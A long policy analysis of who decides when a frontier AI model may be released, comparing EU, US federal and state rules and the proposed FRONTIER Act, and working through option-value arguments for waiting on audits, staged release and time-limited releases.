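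Under Measure 1.2, a company that signs must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It first identifies the severe harms the model could cause, and must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies.

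Under Measure 4.2, the company may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, and repeat the assessment with better safeguards. The measure applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, so as written it also covers internal deployment.

The Code therefore requires a favourable finding, but the company makes that finding itself, using criteria it wrote. For the four harms that every company must consider, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached, and the company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It must also have adopted the framework that contains these criteria at least two weeks before release. Much of the testing may be over by then, so the company could still set its standard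 after seeing the results.

External evaluators must normally test the model too. A company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody qualified, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. The evaluators can't veto the release, but the company must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, whether and how their findings influenced its decision. The Code doesn't say what should happen if an evaluator can't reach a conclusion, as Apollo couldn't with Claude Opus 4.6. The company would presumably have to widen its safety margin.

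Appendix 3.4 says that evaluators need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days, which is one of the longer documented periods.

The AI Office may see the evidence only after release. Under Measure 7.7, a company normally has to submit its full report on the model by the day of release. It can submit the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company files an interim report without delay. The company still has to finish the assessment before release. The interim report must explain why the company judged the risks acceptable, but it can leave out the test results and the external evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may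 not have the data it needs to check that explanation until the full report arrives.

Under Measure 7.6, if a company deliberately changes a released model in a way that materially weakens its case that the risks are acceptable, it must finish a new assessment before the changed version reaches the market. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computation for each answer. The last example matters for products like GPT-5.4 Pro, because a company couldn't assume that the ordinary model's results still applied. A stricter filter wouldn't normally weaken the company's case, so the company could add it immediately.

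### What the European Commission can do

No official approves a model under the Code. A company that has finished its assessment can release the model without waiting for a reply from the AI Office.

The Commission's own powers come from the AI Act and are mainly useful after release. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the company's documents aren't enough to tell whether the company complies, or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts. Article 93 lets it "request" that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

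These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. Companies with models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. The Commission does not appear to have made any company withdraw a model so far. It may lack the staff to check many assessments in detail. When the Code came out, the independent experts who had led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to hire faster.

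### The US government's informal control

The United States has no federal law that requires a check before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework instead. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency assigns after classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who would be the first small group of outside users in a staged release.

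An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The period is only for access. The order doesn't require the government to finish a test before the period ends, and it doesn't say what should happen after a bad result.

The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. According to an article in Just Security, the order could not lawfully have done so, because it relies on no existing statute that grants such a power and Congress has not passed a new one.

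Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing regime, because the government acted after release and without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26, at the government's request, it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events together amount to licensing,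 although no single step does. On this view, OpenAI agreed partly because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Adam Conner, who wrote that piece for the liberal think tank, returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) for the legal publication Lawfare. The government had reportedly finished its framework in early August but hadn't published it. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies such as UK AISI, which didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding the details.

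Conner is right that OpenAI waited for permission in practice, but "licensing" may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. Someone who applies for a licence can usually read the conditions, expect a decision and appeal against a refusal. An AI developer doesn't know what result would lead the government to object, and if it merely agrees to a request, there may be no formal decision to challenge in court.

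The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government is examining the right models. State laws and the AI Act rely partly on thresholds for the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure. Tech Policy Press notes that later training can make a model more capable without taking it over such a threshold, and argues that any trigger, public or classified, should only be a first screen. The federal order's classified tests measure hacking ability more directly, but the order might not cover a model that is poor at hacking and good at helping people make biological weapons.

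### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires transparency and doesn't set a standard that a model has to meet. A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of external evaluators. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

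Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it skips tests that its own framework says must finish before release. But it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully drop a promise to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, if it met those conditions.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is now similar to California's law, but it requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the closest these state laws came to requiring a favourable finding.

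Illinois followed with its own law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The rule applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The rest of the law is largely copied from California and New York (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that the three laws now work as a national standard, because developers are unlikely to build separate models for each state.

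The Illinois audits don't start until January 2028, and they aren't tied to release dates, so an auditor who arrives in December may be examining a model that was released in February. A company with weak standards could also pass every year, because the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own published standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

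### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would partly fix that weakness. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Like the state laws, it would require a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The bill lists posting a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that had hosted a model safely for a year might need a new report to offer the weights for download.

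The bill requires two kinds of audit. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and had more than $50 million in revenue over three years must hire someone each year to check whether it followed its own framework. Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue must also hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. This auditor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for internal deployment. At least every six months, it sends a report to the company and the government at the same time. The company has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the auditor then has a week to judge whether the plan is adequate.

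Under the bill's unusual standard, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. An auditor could therefore find a model quite dangerous and still call its safeguards acceptable because the model might speed up medical research. Safety specialists have no special skill in predicting such benefits, and a developer can always offer an optimistic estimate.

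If an auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, even if it is still in development. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one lasts 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer can also challenge a final order in court.

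Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising federal proposal so far because it licenses auditors instead of writing technical standards into law. That is an advantage because a test fixed by statute in 2026 might be saturated by 2027. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but wanted some of the auditing provisions clarified.

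AVERI also asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are ready. As soon as it became law, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency and auditing, but the first yearly federal audits would not be due until a year later. Licensed auditors would start later still, because the Commerce Department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers get a year after it licenses the first available auditor. If courts read the bill as blocking the Illinois requirement, there could be a long period with no required audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the limits on state law and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

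The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that the full House had not yet voted on any of the AI bills its committees had approved. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

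### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should make developers submit frontier models for vetting and block any model that fails. The country already checks medicines, cars and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Voluntary testing isn't a lasting substitute because a company can withdraw at any time.

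The memo compares CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, with private auditors as possible gatekeepers. CAISI has an obvious claim to the job and could use classified information more easily than a private firm. But government agencies can take years over decisions that AI companies make in months, and the White House could pressure CAISI to favour or punish particular companies. Private auditors might be faster and harder for a president to control, but the companies they audit would pay them, so they could end up approving models without proper scrutiny.

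CAISI would also need more money. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants it to get at least $100 million a year. At the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted, one hacking test built from 20 unpublished software flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, roughly a tenth of CAISI's current budget.

Sexton's main objection to the FRONTIER Act is that it doesn't require anyone outside the company to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. The act's text supports this, since the developer must explain how it uses its risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model but still makes the decision itself. The licensed auditor reports on a set schedule, so if it had reported on Anthropic in January and July of 2026, its first regular report on Fable 5 would have come about a month after the release.

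The bill partly answers this objection by requiring the auditor to file an extra report within seven days if it determines that new abilities or changes to a model have overturned one of its earlier findings. An auditor that worked closely with the company might therefore warn of a problem before release. But the bill doesn't require the company to show the auditor each new model in time, or to wait for an opinion. Adding such a duty would take a fairly small change to the text, but the practical effect would be large because auditors would need enough staff to keep up with every major release.

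### An official's duty and a developer's choice

The table compares the main regimes by who judges a model and who can stop it.

| Regime | Required before or at release | Who judges the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | A finished risk assessment and a finding that the risks are acceptable | The developer | The developer, or the Commission through its powers under the Act |
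| US executive order | Nothing, though the developer can offer early access | Unclear, because the framework is secret | Nobody under the order itself, but the government has used export controls |
| California and New York | A published report | The developer | The developer |
| Illinois | Much the same, with a separate yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A published report | The developer, with regular reviews by an auditor | The developer, or the Commerce Secretary if catastrophe is imminent |

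A canvassing board must certify the result once the canvass is complete, so it has much less freedom than anyone listed in the last two columns. Its members have no authority to decide whether the winner is fit for office.

A developer, by contrast, can hold back a model that has passed every test, or release one before testing is finished if its own framework allows that. The Commerce Secretary would also have discretion under the FRONTIER Act, which says the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order. The bill wouldn't require the Secretary to act even if an auditor warned of an imminent catastrophe from a company with allies in the White House. Political influence could therefore allow the release of a dangerous model, and it could also block a safe one.

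The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. It prefers that companies voluntarily give CAISI their most novel models a few weeks before release. "Inevitably" seems too strong, but the worry is reasonable. The Trump administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it ordered the Fable 5 shutdown, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether safety was the real reason.

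The June shutdown is also evidence against the institute's solution. The government had no formal approval process for releases at the time, only voluntary testing and an order that disclaimed licensing, but it still stopped a model. Declining to write rules for refusing a release left the government with the same power to stop one and fewer limits on that power.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to describe the danger in writing and normally give the company a chance to fix it before issuing an order. The order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it, whereas in June Anthropic had to work out for itself what would satisfy the government. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the company met those conditions, which is the closest the bill comes to election certification.

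These limits might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. The export controls lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days allowed for a provisional order, and courts generally couldn't review an order at that stage. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a president who gave another reason, such as keeping technology from China, might still be able to use export controls.

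The weakness of self-certification is that the company that gains from a release also judges whether it is safe. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could check its repaired safeguards, and nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding whether that was good enough. No known disaster followed, but a company's overconfidence may do no harm for years and then a great deal at once. The harm from political interference is easier to see, in weeks of lost access and angry customers.

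A legislature could try to avoid both problems by copying election law. Independent auditors would test the model against a published standard. If they reported that it passed, an official would have to clear it for release, and the developer could go to court if the official refused. This would work well for questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether testers had attacked the final version of the safeguards for the required number of hours.

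This system would work less well for deciding whether a model gives someone substantial help with a weapon. Canvassers can have a strict duty because their task is mostly arithmetic, but this decision requires judgement. The auditor would make that judgement, so the auditor's independence would matter more than the official's. The FRONTIER Act gives auditors conflicting incentives. They should be cautious because they can lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. But each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, which rewards leniency, and the bill protects auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

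Whether it is more dangerous to let the company decide or to give a government a veto depends partly on how the model is released. If the model is hosted, a government that can act quickly after release has less need for a veto beforehand, and a veto used for political reasons would still do harm. If the weights are open, nobody can recall them, so the case for having someone other than the company decide is much stronger.

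American law may be weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right points. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. The First Amendment could be one obstacle. If courts treat publishing a model as speech, the government would probably need clear standards, prompt decisions and quick court review, and it would have to justify each refusal to allow a release.

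## The argument for waiting, premise by premise

Whoever decides when to release a model needs a reason to wait for an unfinished audit. The case for the election rule carries over to AI as an argument with four premises:

1. Release has effects that nobody can undo.
2. The audit could reveal a reason not to release the model.
3. Someone would act on that finding.
4. Waiting costs less than the expected loss it prevents (the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of preventing it).

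Waiting achieves nothing if any of the first three premises is completely false, and it is worth less if one is only partly true. The argument can therefore succeed for an open-weight model and fail for a hosted one.

### Option value

Economists developed this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce a project's net benefits and justify some restriction on it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

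Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until information arrives. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. The government can still clear a preserved forest later, but it can't bring back a cleared one, and nobody knows yet whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. In the OECD's figures, preserving the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 in both cases.

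Suppose that both cases are equally likely and that clearing the forest immediately is worth 200 (the odds and the 200 are invented here). Preserving the forest for ever is worth 190 on average, so a simple comparison favours clearing it now. But a government that waits can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth 230 on average. Waiting therefore gains 30 over the best immediate commitment. In general,

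gain from waiting = E[max(P, C₁)] − max(E[P], C₀)

where P is the worth of preserving the forest, C₁ of clearing it later and C₀ of clearing it immediately, and E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The gain can be negative. If clearing the forest immediately were worth 250, waiting would lose 20.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it. A developer gains nothing from delaying a release if it runs no useful tests, or if it runs excellent tests but would release the model whatever they found.

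The original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices such as clearing a forest. The result can fail when the choice is a matter of degree, so it applies more directly to publishing a model's weights than to opening a hosted model to a few more users.

### Effects that cannot be undone

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A hosted release is only partly irreversible, because the developer can patch the model to prevent further harm. But hosting has little advantage over publishing the weights if nobody notices a flaw until the damage is done.

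A staged release limits the permanent effects by restricting who has access, but this works only while the model stays hosted. If a developer sends the weights to 50 vetted organisations, a single leak turns the first stage into a general release.

### What an audit could find

Auditors can look for a dangerous ability before anyone outside the company uses the model. They are much less likely to find a problem that arises from how millions of people use it, such as the emotional reliance on ChatGPT that OpenAI underestimated in 2025. This is a serious objection to waiting, because some evidence comes only from real use. The OECD likewise concludes that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance.

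The objection supports a small first release more than an immediate full one, because the first users can provide some of the missing evidence. Those users may differ from the public, though. Security engineers at large companies will quickly discover whether a model can find software flaws, but they won't show how a lonely teenager or a determined criminal would use it.

The value of finding a problem before release also depends on how the model is released. With open weights, a finding after release is almost useless. If the developer hosts the model, auditors who finish a month after release can still prompt a patch, so waiting for them prevents only that month's harm.

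No audit will find everything. Anthropic said in June that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak for models like Fable 5 eventually.

### Who would act

If an audit finds a problem before release, the developer can postpone the model, but after release it has to withdraw a product that customers are already paying for. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted the Trump administration's requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The company suspended the model when it received a legal order. Anthropic thought the finding was trivial, so its resistance doesn't show that it would ignore a serious one. But a company with hundreds of millions of users and an upcoming stock market listing will want stronger evidence to recall a model than to postpone it.

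Staged release makes it easier to act on a bad finding, because the developer can respond by not expanding access. The first users lose nothing, and nobody else has come to depend on the model. With open weights, the developer can't restrict access after release, so it has to act before then.

Waiting for an audit is worth little if the developer will probably ignore the finding. If the developer has a 50 percent chance of acting on it, the audit provides half the benefit it would if action were certain. Developers can therefore make an audit more valuable with little effort by publishing in advance which findings would stop a release.

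### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a serious flaw, and a 60 percent chance that auditors will find it if it exists. Patching after release would avert 90 percent of the loss for a hosted model and none of it for an open-weight model.

Let L be the loss if the flaw is present and nobody patches it, and C the cost of waiting for the audit. Waiting pays if

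p × d × (1 − r) × L > C

where p is the chance of a flaw, d is the chance that auditors find it, and r is the share of the loss that a later patch would avert.

For the hosted model, the multiplier is 0.02 × 0.60 × 0.10, or 0.0012, so waiting is worthwhile if the loss is more than about 833 times the cost of delay. For the open-weight model, the multiplier is 0.02 × 0.60 × 1, or 0.012, so the threshold falls to about 83 times the cost.

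If a flaw would cause $1 billion of damage, it is worth spending up to $1.2 million on waiting when the model is hosted, and up to $12 million when its weights are open. A large developer could easily lose more than $1.2 million by delaying a major model for a few weeks. If the flaw would cause $100 billion of damage, the limits rise to $120 million and $1.2 billion.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

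- The developer always acts on a finding, and acting before release prevents the whole loss.
- If the auditors miss the flaw, waiting makes no difference.
- The auditors never raise a false alarm.
- The model does no harm while the developer waits.
- A loss ten times as large counts exactly ten times as much.

The assumption about false alarms has a modest effect on the thresholds. If auditors wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound models, and each false alarm caused three more delays of the same length, the thresholds would rise by about 15 percent, to roughly 956 and 96. The assumption about large losses may matter more, because many people would make extra sacrifices to avoid a catastrophe that a society couldn't recover from. They would therefore wait at lower ratios.

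Varying the chance that auditors find the flaw gives the following thresholds.

| Chance that auditors find the flaw | Hosted model: loss must exceed | Open-weight model: loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 times the cost of delay | 500 times |
| 30% | 1,667 times | 167 times |
| 60% | 833 times | 83 times |
| 90% | 556 times | 56 times |

A perfect audit of the hosted model would lower its threshold only to 500, the same threshold as for an open-weight model whose auditors have a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw. With these numbers, whether a developer can patch the model matters more than how good the audit is.

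The 90 percent figure for patching is the most doubtful. If the flaw is hard to notice and patching averts only half the loss, the hosted model's threshold falls from 833 to 167. The chance of a flaw also varies widely between releases. For a model with new abilities and a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, the original thresholds fall to 167 and 17. For a small update with a 0.2 percent chance, they rise to 8,333 and 833. Requiring the same audit before every release would therefore be too strict for some releases and too lax for others.

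### Rivals that do not wait

The cost of delay includes the customers a developer may lose to a rival that doesn't wait. A rival's release can also reduce the benefit of waiting. If the rival's similar model would cause half of the loss anyway, waiting can prevent only the other half, and the thresholds double to about 1,667 and 167.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar ability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, imitate a hosted model or use a foreign one, while a small organisation defending its own systems often can't. Withholding a model could therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

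Commey treats the time until each group finds a substitute as random, with a constant yearly rate λ. The chance that a group has found one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey assumes rather than measures the baseline rates, which are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, attackers would have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute after a year, and defenders a 50 percent chance. After four weeks, about the testing period the EU Code gives as an example, the chances would be only 7 and 5 percent. The objection about rivals is therefore much stronger against withholding a model indefinitely than against finishing an audit.

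Amateur attackers have few substitutes even after a year, so a public release gives them nearly the full ability. Partly for this reason, Commey finds no policy that is always best. Controlled access, a head start for defenders, and two kinds of open release are each best for some values of the unknowns.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) estimated that many other companies would have models like Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If that was right, Anthropic could have spent several more weeks on tests without losing most of its lead. A developer only two weeks ahead of its rivals would have a harder choice, and one company's promise to wait would then achieve less than a rule that covered all of them.

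### Delayed benefits and the defenders

Delay also keeps the model from people who would use it well. This problem is most serious in cybersecurity, where the ability to find flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model attackers and defenders as racing over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or compare the patched program with the old one to see what changed. The attacker has the same advantage whether both sides get a new AI model on the same day or neither gets it. The defender does best with a period of exclusive access to the model, and the developer chooses its length by weighing the extra protection against the drawbacks of delaying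 release.

Landolt and colleagues estimated each side's abilities by questioning a panel of language models, which is a weak basis for choosing a particular number of weeks. But the case for giving defenders access first depends mainly on how long patching software takes, and there is good evidence that it is slow.

Anthropic tried this order of release with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 7, 2026. It began with about 50 partners and added roughly 150 more on June 2. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 large US firms that had access with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed in their own software, an increase of about 36 a month per firm. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

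Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers. Before the programme, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by about 0.9 percentage points. This doesn't show that attacks became less common, because the number of exploited flaws didn't change. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody exploited.

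Mosk acknowledges other weaknesses in the comparison. Anthropic chose the firms, Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and the data don't show whether users installed the patches. Still, the increase is large, and disclosures by Chinese firms showed no comparable rise.

Project Glasswing partly answers the objection about delayed benefits, because it gave some of the most important defenders access before general release. Many others still had to wait. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, but about 200 organisations had access to this one after the June expansion. Independent researchers who sell their findings to software companies had no access. According to Mosk, those who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times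 as many in other companies' code. That shift may have helped some of the excluded firms a little.

### Waiting without a deadline

Safety audits have no natural end and no fixed deadline like the start of a new term of office, so a promise to wait for one to finish could delay a release indefinitely.

Better tests may always be a few months away, and a developer that always waited for them would never release anything. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a similar problem for businesses deciding when to adopt AI, in which faster expected progress can make AI more attractive overall but full adoption today less attractive, because next year's system will be better.

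The formula in the worked example suggests when to stop testing. Suppose the possible loss is $10 billion and each week of delay costs $5 million. Each percentage point that auditors add to their chance of finding the flaw is worth $200,000 for the hosted model and $2 million for the open-weight one. Another week of testing is therefore worthwhile if it adds at least 25 points for the hosted model or 2.5 points for the open-weight one. The first week or two of a good audit might add 25 points, but later weeks probably wouldn't, so the hosted model should be released fairly soon while auditors keep testing the open-weight one.

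Nobody can measure these percentages accurately. Before testing starts, a developer could still set a deadline, say how much testing it expects to finish by then, and name the person who must decide whether to extend the deadline. It should also decide what happens if the evidence is unclear on that day. The cautious default for an open-weight model is to keep the weights private, and for a hosted model it could be a release to a smaller group.

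A model kept private may still do harm inside the company. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyzes when to pause AI development for safety research, including the danger that continues during the pause. Pausing early protects people for longer, but what the research finds may be out of date by the time stronger models arrive. Auditors face much the same tradeoff when they test an early checkpoint.

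### Staged release

A developer can also offer a hosted preview to a small group while auditors finish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the preview provides half the benefits a full release would provide during that time. Suppose also that the group's use carries 5 percent of the possible loss, and that patching averts 90 percent of that. For a model that will stay hosted, the preview is then better than an immediate full release if the possible loss exceeds about 439 times the benefits forgone in a full delay. For a developer that plans to publish the weights after the preview, the figure is about 42.

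Waiting with no release beats this preview only if the loss is more than about 8,333 times the cost, so staged release is the best choice over a wide range of loss-to-cost ratios. This result depends heavily on the 5 percent figure, which would be far too low if a thief could copy the weights from a partner or if the partners included a careless government agency.

The first stage also has to last long enough for the first users to do something with it. Commey notes that defenders get an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the first stage lasts τ years, the chance of this is

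[μ ÷ (μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after it launched Project Glasswing. If defenders need two months on average (an invented figure) and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, a 63-day head start succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Six months would raise that to 84 percent, and no head start, however long, would raise it above 86 percent. Anthropic was in a better position than this because the filters on Fable 5 kept most attackers from using its hacking ability.

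The patching figures suggest that 63 days was a short time for patching. Anthropic estimated in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated May 22, that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software. They had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The industry customarily publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, so a flaw found on launch day would have been due for publication on July 6, almost four weeks after Fable 5 became public.

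Anthropic hadn't published a test that the first stage had to pass before a wider release. On June 2 it wrote that it hadn't yet developed strong enough safeguards, and it released Fable 5 a week later. The filters were presumably almost ready by then, and testers had been attacking them for weeks. But UK AISI hadn't finished its attack, and outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic widened access because the safeguards had met a standard or because it was ready to launch.

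### Stricter safeguards while a question is open

A developer can also release a model and treat it as dangerous until someone shows that it isn't. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections, although it hadn't determined whether the model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons well enough to need them. The protections included filters on what users asked and what the model answered, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's servers, because copying a large model takes a lot of traffic.

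This was possible because Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards before it had a model that needed them, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. If it had waited for a clear result, it might have had to rush the safeguards or postpone the release.

Stricter safeguards reduce the value of waiting. If they would prevent 80 percent of the loss from the flaw in the worked example, the hosted model's threshold rises fivefold, to about 4,167 times the loss from delay. The developer still has to finish auditing the safeguards before release. Safeguards provide almost no protection for open weights, because people who download the weights can leave out the filters.

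Companies that sign the EU Code recognise the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Under the European Commission's text, this means only that companies should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. The text doesn't use the principle to choose between waiting and adding safeguards.

### Release with an expiry date

A third compromise is to release a hosted model for a fixed period and end access unless somebody renews it. Sexton wants government decisions to release or block a model to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for audits. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and that it lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

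A developer could combine the two by releasing a model for 90 days based on an unfinished audit and naming the tests that evaluators must complete in that time. On day 90 a named executive would have to read the results and renew the release in writing. Without a renewal, access would shrink to the vetted group that had the model first, and everyone else would go back to an older model.

What happens by default at the deadline matters more than when the deadline falls. If the developer promises only to "review" the model after 90 days, it can hold a short meeting and carry on with half the tests missing. If access to the model ends unless it is renewed, the developer has a strong commercial reason to finish the tests. Automatic expiry would also give evaluators more bargaining power, since the developer would need their results to keep selling the model.

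Businesses may refuse to build on a model that could disappear in three months. The developer could reduce the problem by announcing the date at launch and keeping the older model available, but some customers would still prefer a rival's permanent product. An expiry date therefore has some of the drawbacks of delay, and it is better suited to a release with one or two important questions left than to a routine update.

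An expiry date does nothing for open weights, because the copies keep working.

### How a provisional release becomes permanent

Without an expiry date, a provisional release becomes permanent if nobody does anything. The evaluators move on to the next model, and the people who listed the unfinished tests get other work. After six months without a known disaster, the release looks safe, though a model with a hard-to-notice flaw would have the same record.

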